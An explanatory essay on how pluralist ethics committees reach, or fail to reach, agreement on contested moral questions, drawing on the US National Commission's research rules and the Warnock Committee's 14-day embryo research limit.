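# Can pluralist deliberative committees settle contested moral questions, and where do they fail?

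## What would it mean for a committee to settle a moral question?

A pluralist committee is a group of people with different moral, religious or philosophical outlooks whom a government, hospital or company appoints to advise or decide on a moral question. Many of the best-documented examples come from medicine. Hospital ethics committees help when doctors, patients and families cannot agree on a treatment. National ethics councils, often with government backing, advise on new technologies, health care and social policy (Koporc et al., 2026). *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* reports broad agreement that such councils need laypeople as well as members from many disciplines.

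In 1982 the British government set up a committee of inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Among other things, it considered donor insemination, in which a woman conceives with sperm from a man who is not her partner. Some people thought this was a form of adultery, while others welcomed it as a remedy for infertility or a way for single people and same-sex couples to have children. People could continue to disagree, but Parliament could pass only one law. Warnock (1985) points out in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that moral opinion in a society can contradict itself, while the law "must be definite and unambiguous" and binds even people who reject its ethical basis.

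The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the term "circumstances of politics" for the situation in which a society's citizens feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics* examines this idea. A pluralist committee faces the same need and the same disagreement among a dozen or so people.

### Four senses of "settle"

Settling a moral question might mean finding the correct answer, such as whether donor insemination is wrong. Warnock did not think a committee could do this with authority. Peter Singer and Deane Wells had proposed filling such inquiries with ethical experts, people who reason well and know the main moral theories. Warnock replied that nobody gives up a belief about birth or the family because an expert tells them to, and that philosophically trained members would have no particular reason to agree.

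Settling a moral question might also mean agreeing on a policy, which a committee can do without answering the question itself. On donor insemination, the Warnock Committee recommended a policy and left the moral question open. Its members reasoned that a ban would be unenforceable, since a woman can inseminate herself at home, and that trying to enforce it would mean intruding into people's houses. A ban would also push the practice underground, where nobody screens donors for inherited disease. So they proposed licensed clinics, screening, records and counselling. On surrogacy, most members did reach a moral judgment, that it was wrong, but this did not settle what the law should be. Most still declined to make surrogacy a crime in itself and wanted the criminal law only for commercial agencies.

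Settlements also differ in whether the parties accept them. Warnock hoped for something to which "whatever their mental reservations, everyone would be prepared to consent". This standard is modest because a person can consent and still feel defeated. A more demanding standard is acceptance without defeat, where a party can endorse the outcome for its own reasons and need not see it as a loss.

Finally, settling a question can mean adopting a rule that lasts. Why the rule lasts matters as well as how long. It may survive because people on every side have come to support it, or because no side yet has the votes to overturn it, and only in the first case is it safe when the votes change.

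In practice, a committee can meet some of these four tests (correctness, policy, acceptance and durability) without meeting the others. In 1981 the President's Commission, a US federal body on medical ethics, published *Defining Death*, which recommended a uniform legal definition. The vast majority of states quickly accepted it, but scholars went on attacking the report's reasoning. The Institute of Medicine's *Criteria for Success* (1995) accordingly rates the document "a smashing success" as policy while allowing that it might deserve a lower score for intellectual integrity. Asking only whether the commission "settled" the matter would hide this difference, so the sections below apply all four tests to each case.

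### Forms of agreement

Committee members can agree more or less deeply. The philosopher Martin Benjamin, who had served on a committee, drew up the most useful scale for this. It has full agreement at one end and a vote at the other (Benjamin 1995, in *The Value of Consensus*).

In a complete consensus, members agree on both the recommendation and the reasons for it. The Warnock Committee came close on in vitro fertilisation with a couple's own egg and sperm, where members found no moral problem. Benjamin expects this to be uncommon. People rarely send a committee a question on which everyone already agrees, and they usually pick members for their differences. Complete consensus is more likely at the end of a discussion than at the start, especially when the question is so new that nobody arrived with a position to defend.

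In an overlapping consensus, members reach the same conclusion from different moral premises. Benjamin's example is a US commission on research with human subjects. Its eleven members agreed even on detailed recommendations and then justified them separately, the Catholics on Catholic principles and the humanists on humanist ones.

The term "overlapping consensus" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to whole societies. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asks how a democracy can hold together when its citizens will never share one religion or philosophy. His model case has three groups of citizens. The first supports basic liberties because its religious faith leads to a principle of toleration. The second does so because it follows a general liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third relies on no wider doctrine and holds that the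 political values at stake normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three support the same conception of justice on moral grounds.

Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement like a treaty between rival states, which each side keeps only while it benefits. We can tell the two apart by asking whether a party would still honour the agreement if it became dominant. Rawls thinks sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so any toleration between them depended on a balance of forces. The test is also a good one for the durability of a committee's agreement, though Benjamin uses Rawls's idea more loosely. Rawls's citizens share principles of justice and differ in their reasons for accepting them, whereas the commissioners could not agree even on the principles.

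Compromise is an agreement in which each side concedes something and still thinks its own first position was better. Benjamin's example is the Warnock Committee's proposal to allow research on human embryos for fourteen days after fertilisation and forbid it afterwards, although some members dissented. Spang (2023), in the review *Compromise in Political Theory*, distinguishes compromise from consensus by saying that the parties to a compromise agree *to* the terms without agreeing *with* them, so regret is normal. For the same reason, Benjamin denies that a compromise closes the matter, since any member may keep trying to persuade the others that their original position was right.

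The last possibility is majority rule by prior consent. Suppose a hospital committee splits between two rules for allocating its last intensive-care bed, and every member thinks either rule is better than none. They may all agree to vote and support whichever rule wins. The prior agreement matters a great deal to Benjamin because, if some members never consented to a vote, the result belongs only to those who voted for it, and nobody may fairly present it as the whole committee's view.

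Writers differ in how they use "consensus" and "compromise". Benjamin ends by calling all four arrangements forms of consensus, and Walker and Lovat (2022), in *The Moral Authority of Consensus*, apply the word to much of what other theorists call compromise. Here, "consensus" means agreement by all members on a recommendation, and "compromise" keeps its narrower sense, except where Benjamin's argument depends on the broad one.

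The scale describes where members end up, but they can get there by different routes. Numerical resolution ends a dispute with a quantity, such as a midpoint, a set of weights or a count of votes. It suits disputes over money better than disputes over principle, because money is easy to divide. Conceptual resolution ends a dispute by changing the question, or the categories used to frame it, so that the old positions become compatible. The Warnock Committee tried to change the question by asking how people ought to treat an embryo instead of when life begins.

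### Why agreement might carry weight

Benjamin distinguishes strategic from normative reasons for a committee to seek agreement among its members. The strategic reason is that agreement helps to get a recommendation adopted. Normative reasons concern whether agreement gives anyone a better reason to think the recommendation is right.

Morris Abram, who chaired the President's Commission, and the attorney Susan Wolf argued in 1984 that a commission needs something close to unanimity to have any effect, because it "has only the power of persuasion". A court or a legislature can act on a bare majority because its decisions bind people whether or not they find them convincing. A divided commission merely adds some possible arguments to the public debate. Diversity makes unanimity harder to reach, but legislators will take more notice when people who usually disagree have converged.

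The argument is plausible, but the same commission's work on access to health care shows what can be lost in reaching unanimity. The staff wanted to speak of a right to health care and most commissioners did not, so the commission settled on a "societal obligation" to provide access. Ronald Bayer, who reviewed the deliberations, objected that this took away the language badly served patients could use to press a claim. Baruch Brody complained that the commission had hidden a real disagreement about distributive justice, and would have done better to set out the rival theories and ask society to choose. Warnock went further and treated division as a merit. She wrote that ministers may have hoped for one clear voice, but that an undivided committee would have been unrepresentative.

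Agreement does not guarantee influence either. Jonathan Moreno's encyclopedia entry *Consensus, Role and Authority of* discusses Mark Kuczewski's comparison of two issues. Bioethicists helped build a social consensus on when doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment, but they had no such success with universal health insurance, which many of them publicly supported. Abram and Wolf therefore show at most that a powerless body needs near-unanimity to have influence, not that near-unanimity is enough.

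An older objection to the normative case is that agreement does not make a view true. A committee's acceptance of a view is a fact about opinion, and no moral conclusion follows from that fact alone. Even Moreno, a leading defender of consensus in bioethics, concedes this. He holds that the quality of the arguments and the fairness of the process are what count.

Benjamin concedes it too. He claims only that consensus, in the broad sense that takes in compromises and agreed votes, carries some moral weight under certain conditions:

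- The situation requires a single policy, on a question where people are genuinely uncertain or reasonably disagree.
- The members have, or can call on, all the relevant expertise and knowledge of the moral and religious views in play, with emphasis on the viewpoints of patients and citizens.
- They make a concerted effort to find every reasonable position and consider it fairly.
- No member or coalition dominates the gathering of information, the discussion or the decision.
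- They reach an informed and uncoerced agreement on what each of them regards as the best answer for institutional or social purposes.

Much depends on what "reasonable" means. A rational person, in Benjamin's usage, chooses effective means to carefully chosen ends. A reasonable person also gives fair consideration to other people's reasonable ends, for those people's sake. A doctor who deceives a competent patient into accepting a beneficial treatment may be rational but is not reasonable. Benjamin holds that free societies will always contain conflicting reasonable outlooks. He excludes outlooks that endorse slavery or wanton cruelty because they violate either the principle of utility or Kant's demand that we never treat people merely as means. Unanimity among a committee of slaveholders would therefore carry no moral weight.

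Benjamin argues that when reasonable outlooks conflict, people cannot decide between them by impersonal reasoning, or at least not yet. The hospital or the country still needs one rule. An agreement that meets his conditions takes account of both facts, and so it shifts the burden of proof to dissenters. They must now explain what is wrong with the recommendation as a basis for agreement in a plural society, because it is no longer enough to point out that it conflicts with their own morality.

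Benjamin's example is the 1991 ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing, the US transplant body, on which he sat. Its members disagreed about how to rank medical benefit against fairness to everyone waiting for an organ. They decided that policy should give the two "equal status" because each side's arguments were plausible but not conclusive. Benjamin says a person might reject that as private morality but could not reasonably reject it as public policy. He sets three conditions: the policy must be coherent and acknowledge the disagreement, incorporate important elements of that person's own position, and respect as many reasonable positions as any workable alternative would.

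This is a good reply to the objection, but it works by giving up the claim that the policy is correct. It supports the claim that people with different outlooks have reason to accept the policy, and even that claim is stronger in some disputes than in others. Benefit and fairness both come in degrees, so each side of the organ debate could see its own value reflected in the result. (Equal status is also rather vague, because it rules out ignoring either value but leaves open which patient gets the liver.) But someone who believes that a practice kills a person will see much less of that belief reflected in a rule that permits the practice within limits.

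Walker and Lovat claim more boldly that inclusive, uncoerced dialogue gives its decision moral authority for the people involved, in that situation. But they chiefly have in mind patients, families and clinicians who will live with the result, and they explicitly distinguish this from "ethics-by-committee". Their view is also hard to apply to people who will not argue on its terms. If parents refuse chemotherapy for a child on religious grounds and will not engage in rational dialogue, Walker and Lovat say that the parents may have excluded themselves and that the state may act in their place. State intervention may well be right for the child, but it is hard to describe as consensus.

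Other critics dispute Benjamin's starting point, the need for a single policy. In *Moral Consensus in Bioethics*, Trotter describes a split between bioethicists who want consensus as a basis for public policy and a more libertarian group, himself included, who would leave moral communities largely free to follow their own standards. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu, 2015) argues that it is a mistake to require professional consensus before doctors limit life-sustaining treatment. The objection has less force against committees that write national rules. Two hospitals can reach different decisions about similar patients, but a country cannot run one organ waiting list on two incompatible sets of priorities.

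## Can members agree on what to do while disagreeing about why?

Martin Benjamin took his example of an overlapping consensus from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, whose Catholic and humanist members gave separate reasons for the same rules. The US Congress created the commission in 1974 after several scandals over experiments on people. In the most notorious, according to *A Tribute to Tom L. Beauchamp* in Bioethics Today, government-sponsored researchers studied hundreds of African American men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated.

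Congress asked the commission when researchers could ethically use human subjects, especially fetuses, children, prisoners and people in mental institutions. Five of its eleven members were scientists or doctors. The others were three lawyers, a bioethicist, a professor of Christian ethics and the president of the National Council of Negro Women. The commission held hearings, commissioned papers and deliberated in public until 1978, taking one group of subjects at a time. The federal health department had to turn each recommendation into regulation or explain why it refused.

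The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the commission's staff, recalls in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that the commissioners nearly always came close to agreement, although many onlookers had expected a "Babel of rival opinions". They never split into scientists against the rest. According to Toulmin, they agreed as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with clearer ones. They began to disagree afterwards, when they asked themselves which principles justified the result.

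Toulmin concluded from this that principles could not be the source of the commissioners' confidence, because they were surer about, say, the right consent procedure for research on five-year-olds than about the principles that supposedly supported it. He came to think that people appeal to principles to connect a shared moral judgment with their own wider religious or philosophical commitments, so we learn more about Catholicism than about ethics from Catholic principles.

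### From clear cases to hard ones

Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, the commission's bioethicist, later wrote a book about this way of reasoning, whose old name is casuistry. It has had a bad reputation since the 1650s, when Blaise Pascal attacked Jesuit confessors for making allowances for rich and high-born penitents. A casuist starts with a case in which everyone can see what is right or wrong, then takes a slightly harder case and asks how it resembles the first and whether the differences matter. Toulmin compares this to the common law, in which judges extended liability for harm step by step.

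In the National Commission's *Research Involving Children* (1977), the commissioners applied much the same method to progressively riskier studies. They began with risks that hardly anyone objects to. Parents let their children do many slightly dangerous things, and some of these do the child no particular good. The commissioners therefore rejected the view that parents may permit only risks that are likely to benefit the child as "too stringent and artificial". They held that parents may agree to a study that poses "minimal risk", meaning no more risk than daily life or a routine check-up for a healthy child. Their examples included blood samples and most questionnaires.

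Some research carries more than minimal risk but may help the child who takes part. The closest clear case is ordinary medicine, where a doctor weighs risks and benefits for a single patient. An experimental drug might qualify if a child is seriously ill and every available treatment has failed. The commissioners required that the expected benefit justify the risk, and that the balance of benefit and risk be at least as good for the child as under any alternative.

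The hardest cases were studies with more than minimal risk and no benefit to the child. Suppose a sick child regularly has spinal taps as part of treatment, and researchers studying the same illness want to do one more. Ordinary medical practice can't settle whether this is acceptable, because the extra tap is not treatment. Most commissioners returned to the idea of normal risk and reasoned that a procedure could be normal for this child even if it would not be for a healthy one. They would allow such research only if the risk was a minor increase over minimal, the procedure resembled what children with the condition already went through, and the knowledge was vitally important for understanding or treating that condition.

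Beyond this point the commissioners had no clear case to reason from. They imagined an epidemic in which a risky vaccine trial on children might prevent a disaster, but declined to decide in the abstract whether such a trial should be allowed. They recommended that any real case go to a national ethics board and the head of the responsible department, with public comment and notice to Congress.

The commissioners adopted all their recommendations on children unanimously except the rule about familiar procedures, which passed nine to two. Robert Turtle, one of the lawyers, rejected the analogy behind it. He argued that children who already face extra risks because of an illness have, if anything, a stronger claim to protection, and that looser rules for sick children would steer researchers towards them. Turtle was reasoning as a casuist too, but people who agree on the clear cases can still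 disagree about a new one. He accepted the idea of normal childhood risk and denied that it extended this far.

Turtle's dissent also helps explain how the commissioners reached their other agreements. He wrote that his colleagues had made specific changes to address all of his many reservations except this one. For example, he feared that the government would respond to another swine flu scare with a "kiddie draft" of research subjects, and the requirement to notify Congress eased that fear. Toulmin's account leaves out this bargaining over safeguards.

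### Why stop at the cases?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar view by studying courts. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he points out that judges can often agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about the general theory of free speech or equality behind it. Sunstein thinks their silence about the theory is often useful because it saves time and leaves room for views to change. It also limits the losing side's defeat, since a narrow ruling does not declare their deepest convictions false.

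The two theories answer different questions. Toulmin defends casuistry as a method for reaching agreement, on the ground that people know particular cases better than they know principles. Sunstein explains why a group might reasonably stop once it has agreed on the cases. His argument would hold even if one moral theory were true and some members knew it, because the group would still have to decide before everyone was convinced. It also suggests how members can accept a result without conceding anything, as when a Catholic commissioner who supports a consent rule for Catholic reasons votes with a humanist.

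However, a rule is harder for other people to apply when its makers haven't agreed on the reason for it. The second dissenter on the children's report, the physician Robert Cooke, complained that the commissioners had given local review boards neither guidelines nor examples for judging what counts as a "minor" increase in risk. He expected the boards to reach very different answers. An agreed reason for the rule would have helped guide their judgments. Instead, the commissioners printed two alternative sets of reasons for their recommendations. One commissioner, the law professor David Louisell, wrote that he hoped this would not cause confusion.

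### Did the commissioners share principles after all?

An obvious difficulty for Toulmin's account is that the National Commission also identified the basic ethical principles of research, as Congress had told it to. Its *Belmont Report*, which grew out of a four-day meeting in February 1976, sets out three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. According to Beauchamp, respect for persons requires informed consent in practice, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires choosing subjects fairly. Brock, in *Public Moral Discourse*, takes the three principles to be the basis for the commission's recommendations.

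Tom Beauchamp, the staff philosopher who drafted the report, described the work differently from Toulmin in a 2004 interview with the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP's *Tom Beauchamp*), though he was not replying to him. He remembers "complete agreement" on the three principles as categories, and describes them as the framework within which the commission operated. He also gives less weight to Tuskegee. Toulmin had told the health department (HHS) that Tuskegee was an undoubted wrong against which the commissioners could compare harder questions, although he misremembered the study as one involving injections of cancerous material. Beauchamp thought Tuskegee served as a warning but did little to help the commissioners decide what should happen to fetuses, children or prisoners.

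Other parts of Beauchamp's story support Toulmin. When Beauchamp asked the staff director what the three principles meant, the director said he was not sure, and was not sure the commissioners knew either. Beauchamp estimates that the commissioners' discussions of the report in session fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript. The commissioners found his draft too philosophical and had him remove the references to Kant and Mill. Toulmin helped finish the text, going through every word with Beauchamp and Jonsen in a single day.

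Much of the conflict arises because the two men mean different things by "principles". Toulmin means Catholic, Jewish or humanist principles, which belong to whole outlooks. The Belmont principles are less ambitious, and people with any of those outlooks can accept them. The commissioners could therefore agree on the Belmont principles while disagreeing about what ultimately justified them. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, Jonsen says his colleagues "believed, as principalists, they worked as casuists".

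The men still differ over whether the three principles made any real difference. The children's report suggests that they made some. The commissioners cited justice as the reason for testing on animals or adults before children. Their rule for extreme cases lists the three principles by name and forbids research that would violate them. Turtle used the commission's own principle of justice to argue against the majority, saying that the burdens of research would fall unduly on sick children. The principles gave members a shared language for raising objections, which is a larger role than Toulmin allows them.

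The principles could not decide hard cases, though, because the commissioners never settled how to weigh them against one another. In the OHRP interview, Beauchamp says that all three counted equally in theory, but that in practice respect for persons came first and justice a distant third. Toulmin told HHS that the commissioners had been "too easily satisfied" with stating the principles and had thought too little about balancing them. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely specified" agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. The commissioners agreed on three general principles and many detailed rules, but much less on how to get from the principles to the rules.

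Beauchamp later developed the approach with James Childress in the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and their theory moved closer to Toulmin's view. Reichlin (2026) finds that from the fourth edition onwards they accepted important parts of the casuists' critique and no longer treated general principles as the foundation for everything else.

### When the clear cases are missing

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects took up research on fetuses first and issued its recommendations on the subject in 1975. Even on this subject, the commissioners adopted most of their sixteen recommendations without opposition. They all supported research intended to treat the fetus. They also agreed that other research on a fetus in the womb should pose little or no risk to it if no abortion was planned.

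The members agreed less when abortion was involved. One proposed rule barred researchers from doing non-therapeutic research on a pregnant woman if the father objected. It passed eight to one for cases where abortion was not at issue, but only five to four for cases where the woman was expected to have an abortion. The second vote was close to the split the joker had predicted.

Louisell was the main dissenter. The majority was willing to allow some research on a fetus outside the womb that was too undeveloped to survive. For this research, they dropped the minimal-risk limit and relied on other restrictions, including a ban on any intrusion that would alter how long the fetus lived. Louisell called such a fetus an infant and wrote, "We do not subject the aged dying to unconsented experimentation". He also wanted any research forbidden on a fetus going to term to be forbidden on one about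 to be aborted.

Louisell was arguing by analogy, as a casuist would, but the majority did not treat his clear case as a guide to this one. Whether a fetus that cannot survive is like a dying old man in the relevant way depends on its moral status (how much its life counts in its own right), which was the point in dispute. More comparisons would not have helped, because each side would have judged them by its own view of the fetus. In the report from which Louisell dissented, the commissioners affirmed that the fetus deserves care and respect but did not directly address whether it is a person. They could leave that question open as long as a rule was acceptable whether or not the fetus was a person. Both sides could accept a strict limit on risk, but they could not agree on a looser limit for a fetus that was going to die anyway.

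Toulmin blames the deadlock over abortion on people who insist on arguing from principle, whether an unqualified "right to life" or an unqualified "right to choose." He prefers the approach he finds in Aquinas and the older common law, where the balance of considerations shifts as a pregnancy advances. But anyone who adopts that approach has already accepted that the claims of the fetus grow stronger by stages, which Louisell's side denies. Louisell appealed to a principle, the equality of all human beings, but he also argued from cases and still could not agree with his colleagues. Embryo research raises the same difficulty, as will any dispute in which the two sides cannot name a similar case that both regard as settled.

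Jonsen says the commissioners planned to send apparently irreconcilable disputes like these to a permanent national Ethical Advisory Board, which would at least study them seriously and in public. About twenty years later, he told another national commission that the board survived only as an ignored requirement in the federal regulations.

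## How did the Warnock Committee reach the 14-day limit on embryo research?

The American commissioners split over how much the life of a fetus counted when it was going to die anyway. Britain's Warnock Committee faced the same disagreement over embryos a few days old. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978, but in the following years the technique worked only about one time in three. Doctors wanted to improve it by studying embryos in the laboratory. IVF often leaves more embryos than a patient can use, so there were plenty to study, but the research would destroy the embryos.

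The committee had sixteen members. Mary Warnock knew almost no biology when she took the chair, according to *Infertility*, a chapter of a biography of her (Graham, 2021). Her colleagues included a gynaecologist, a former editor of *Nature*, two social workers, the Catholic neurologist John Marshall, and Anne McLaren, who ran a Medical Research Council unit on mammalian development. Warnock recalls that some of the doctors were at first reluctant to express moral opinions at all and wanted to keep to professional ethics. The committee's instructions kept abortion out of the discussion.

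Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working on human reproduction sent evidence, and members of the public sent another 695 submissions (Hammond-Browning, 2015, *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*). Not all of it was informative; Graham reports that in Belfast, representatives of four churches insisted on entering by four different doors, then gave virtually identical evidence. The letters were mostly hostile. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, reproduces a tally from the committee's files: 8 letters in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. Warnock did not think such letters measured public opinion, because in her experience the most certain people were also the most vocal, and a committee could easily mistake them for everyone else.

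### Changing the question

Many witnesses and some members started by asking when life begins. They argued that it begins at conception, so the only acceptable thing to do with an embryo was to implant it in a womb. Warnock thought that answering this question would not settle how embryos should be treated, because nobody denied that they were alive. Eggs and sperm are alive and human too, but that does not mean scientists must treat them in any particular way. The committee set the question aside as "a matter of belief as much as science", in the words of a briefing paper by its secretariat.

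Other people asked whether the embryo has rights. It had none in law, so they must have meant moral rights, and asking whether an embryo has a moral right to protection amounts to asking how people ought to treat it. Still others asked whether it was a person. There are criteria for telling a yellow wagtail from a grey one, but no set of criteria will show whether something is a person. Warnock followed John Locke, who had called "person" a forensic term. On this view, calling an embryo a person means deciding that law or morality should treat it as one.

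All these questions looked factual, but answering them required a value judgment. Warnock therefore had the committee ask openly how we ought to treat a human embryo.

Robert Edwards, one of the pioneers of IVF, argued on utilitarian grounds that the research was right because embryos feel no pain and the research could relieve infertility and prevent genetic disease. The committee took these benefits seriously but decided that the absence of pain could not be the only test. That test would have allowed a scientist to keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which Warnock thought nobody would tolerate. The research also destroyed the embryo, which is surely a harm unless the embryo does not count morally. The majority concluded that an embryo does not count in this way at the very start of its development. Warnock called the decision to stop at fourteen days "intuitive, and, perhaps,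 sentimental", and made no apology for this because she believed that morality could not survive without sentiment.

The committee's answer therefore still involved the question of moral status. In the House of Lords debate printed in Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*, the Marquess of Reading complained that the committee had denied that the embryo was a person without ever defining "person". The complaint is fair, but asking how to treat the embryo had a practical advantage. People tend to answer yes or no when asked whether an embryo is a person, but their answer about how to treat it can depend on its age, the purpose of the research and who is supervising.

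### Finding a line

Before the committee discussed research in detail, the committee's secretariat warned members that scientists who supported a time limit tended to suggest one that matched how long they could keep an embryo alive. A technical breakthrough could then remove the reason for the limit. The members needed to base the limit on an important change in the embryo itself. The briefing papers gave three options: five to six days, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb; eleven to twelve days, when implantation ends; and fourteen days.

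On 9 November 1983, fifteen of the sixteen members spent a whole day on the subject. McLaren had written them a discussion paper called "Where to draw the line?", which has disappeared from the files. Franklin thinks it was probably the basis for a diagram and a short description of early development that the members also received, since McLaren published a very similar argument the following year.

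A fertilised egg divides into two cells, then four, then eight, and after some days forms a hollow ball. Most of its cells form the placenta and the membranes around the fetus. Only a small group, the embryonic disc, develops into what the secretariat called "the embryo proper". At about fourteen or fifteen days, a line called the primitive streak appears at one end of the disc. The embryo then starts to form the layers from which its organs will develop.

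The streak was also relevant to individuality. A disc may form one streak, two or none, so until the streak appears, nobody can tell whether the disc will become one individual, twins or nothing at all. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, recalled this argument in a 2008 interview and thought it had persuaded most members. Graham gives more weight to McLaren's argument that an embryo could not conceivably feel pain before the streak appears.

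The argument about twins is weaker than it looks. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, point out that the vast majority of embryos would never split, so in most cases a single individual arguably exists well before the streak appears. The evidence about when twins form has also become less clear. Conjoined twins may very occasionally form as late as twenty-one days, while a rival theory holds that identical twins separate at the first cell division.

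The November meeting went better than the secretariat had feared, but the members did not agree on a number. Croft told the Home Office only that the limit would probably be much earlier than the twenty days its Chief Inspector had suggested. In December, the members chose fourteen days. According to the minutes, some of them proposed it because scientists widely regarded it as reasonable, and it also matched the end of implantation and the first sign of the streak. The figure was probably already familiar, since Greely (2022) writes in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that ethical guidelines had used it for over forty years, which would date it to before the committee first met.

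Although the primitive streak was what mattered, the committee set the limit in days. Warnock told Franklin and a colleague in 2008 that the committee needed something one could "count the days on the calendar" to check. Otherwise, a scientist might argue that another stage of development was more important, or that a particular embryo was developing slowly. Avoiding such disputes was especially important because breaking the rule would be a crime. The geneticist David Galton objected that it was ridiculous to make a criminal of someone who studied a sixteen-day embryo. Warnock compared the rule to a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, which could have been 20 or 40 but still has to be some number.

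In a 2017 passage reprinted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, Warnock wrote that the committee had not chosen fourteen at random, but that "it might have been a different number". Croft was blunter and called the justification "a bit tortuous". It seems that biology gave the committee a reason to set the limit around the third week, and that the needs of the law explain why it chose a particular day.

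### The recommendations and the dissents

The committee recommended that the law give human embryos some protection, but less than it gives a child. Researchers would need a licence for each project and would have to show that the work was scientifically valid and required human embryos. A new authority with a lay chair and a majority of lay members would issue the licences, and inspectors would check that researchers complied with them. Keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days would be a criminal offence. Within that limit, scientists could use embryos left over from IVF or create embryos specifically for research.

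Seven of the sixteen members signed a dissent from some part of the recommendations on embryo research. Marshall and the two social workers, Madeleine Carriline and Jean Walker, opposed all research on embryos. They argued that it should never be allowed because nobody could satisfactorily determine an embryo's status at any stage. Four others objected only to creating embryos for research. Thirteen members therefore accepted research on leftover embryos up to fourteen days, but only nine accepted creating embryos for research.

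Opponents of all embryo research argued that an embryo is a potential person and deserves the same protection as an actual person. Warnock replied that an embryo will become a person only if someone puts it in a womb, and that an egg is a potential person in much the same sense, since it too will become one if certain things happen. People do not usually mourn lost eggs or very early miscarriages. The opponents answered that research embryos were different because someone had deliberately created them. Warnock said that the researchers' motive was good, and she thought there was then nothing more to argue.

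Graham calls Marshall's position inconsistent because Marshall accepted IVF, which also leads to the loss of embryos. This charge seems too quick, because a person can accept that some embryos will die when a couple tries to have a child and still object to using embryos as experimental material.

The last meetings were bad-tempered. At one in Cardiff in March 1984, the members ended up in a hotel bar, and Warnock had to type the drafts herself on a borrowed typewriter. When the committee handed over its report in July, she recalled, its members shuffled off, "probably glad to be rid of each other". Others remembered the experience more fondly. Marshall, who had lost the main argument, said that there had been "no dragooning", and that when Warnock postponed a difficult point, it was often much less difficult when she returned to it.

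### Would moral experts have done better?

The split would not have surprised Singer and Wells. In *The Reproductive Revolution* (1984), they argued that government ethics committees were bound to reach feeble and ambiguous conclusions unless they included ethical experts. Warnock remarked that their experts sounded like reasonably bright people who had taken a first-year course in moral philosophy. She objected only to calling them experts, because in her view the title served only to make ministers and the public accept their conclusions without question.

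The committee's own history mostly supports her. Marshall was a doctor who had heard McLaren's account of the embryo with the other members, and nothing suggests that he dissented because he had misunderstood it. So does Warnock's experience with surrogacy. She was a professional philosopher and led the committee firmly against surrogacy, but she soon found that many people did not share her feelings and admitted that she should not have pressed them so hard as chair.

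Singer and Wells were right, though, that a committee needs someone who can spot bad arguments. Warnock did this when she took apart the questions about life, rights and persons, and she conceded that members who knew some ethical theory would have saved her "a lot of uphill clarification". A philosopher can show a committee that its question is confused, but it is harder to see why the philosopher's answer to the improved question should count for more than anyone else's.

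### A compromise, or a majority getting its way?

Benjamin describes the committee's recommendation as a compromise between two poles. The secretariat had described two such camps in 1983, one that wanted to ban embryo research and one that wanted its benefits, and a two-week limit does appear to fall between them. Warnock gave a different account in 1985. She wrote that nobody on the committee wanted unregulated research, so the choice was between limited research and none, and "between these alternatives there is no halfway". In her account, the committee had simply recommended what most of its members thought right.

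The two readings fit different parts of the decision. On whether to allow any research, Warnock's reading is right. The majority got what it wanted on that question, and the three opponents got none of what they wanted. They did get a regulator, which they supported, but it would license research they thought should never happen.

Benjamin has a better case for calling the time limit on research a compromise, because a difference in days is easy to split. In October 1983 Warnock told the secretariat in confidence that she could find no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, though Croft noted that she recognised that public feeling required a limit. But this was a concession to worried people outside the committee, and it did not bring Marshall, Carriline or Walker into the agreement. An arrangement that one side never accepts is not a compromise in the sense used here.

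Anyone who believed that an early embryo deserved the same protection as a child could reasonably regard the outcome as a defeat. Warnock made some effort to soften it through the choice of words. She had at first insisted on "right" and "wrong", while Croft wrote "appropriate" and "inappropriate" in the minutes. Warnock found his terms mealy-mouthed but came to accept them, because people would accept a law more easily if nobody told them that their views were immoral. The change was considerate but made no difference to the treatment of embryos. The four members who opposed creating embryos for research also lost on that point, although they could support the rest.

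The scientists gave up almost nothing at the time. As Greely notes, for most of the rule's history nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. Rawls's test of a stable agreement is whether a party would still keep it after becoming more powerful than the other side. Nobody could apply that test to the scientists until they were able to keep embryos alive past 14 days.

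### From the report to the law

The government published the report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984), and Parliament received it badly. Most of the bishops who spoke in the Lords that October condemned embryo research outright. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have stopped the research. The bill never became law, but the vote shows how far the committee was from the general consent Warnock had hoped for.

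Five years later Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which allowed research up to fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. Hammond-Browning, following the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the reversal to the scientists' unity and the growing divisions among their religious opponents. Warnock and McLaren lobbied almost constantly during those years. Some churchmen also changed their views. John Habgood, the Archbishop of York, who had trained as a biologist, suggested in the Lords that a human organism gains moral value gradually as it develops, a view that leaves room for research at the start. Supporters used the new word "pre-embryo" for the first fourteen days, which critics attacked as a convenient invention.

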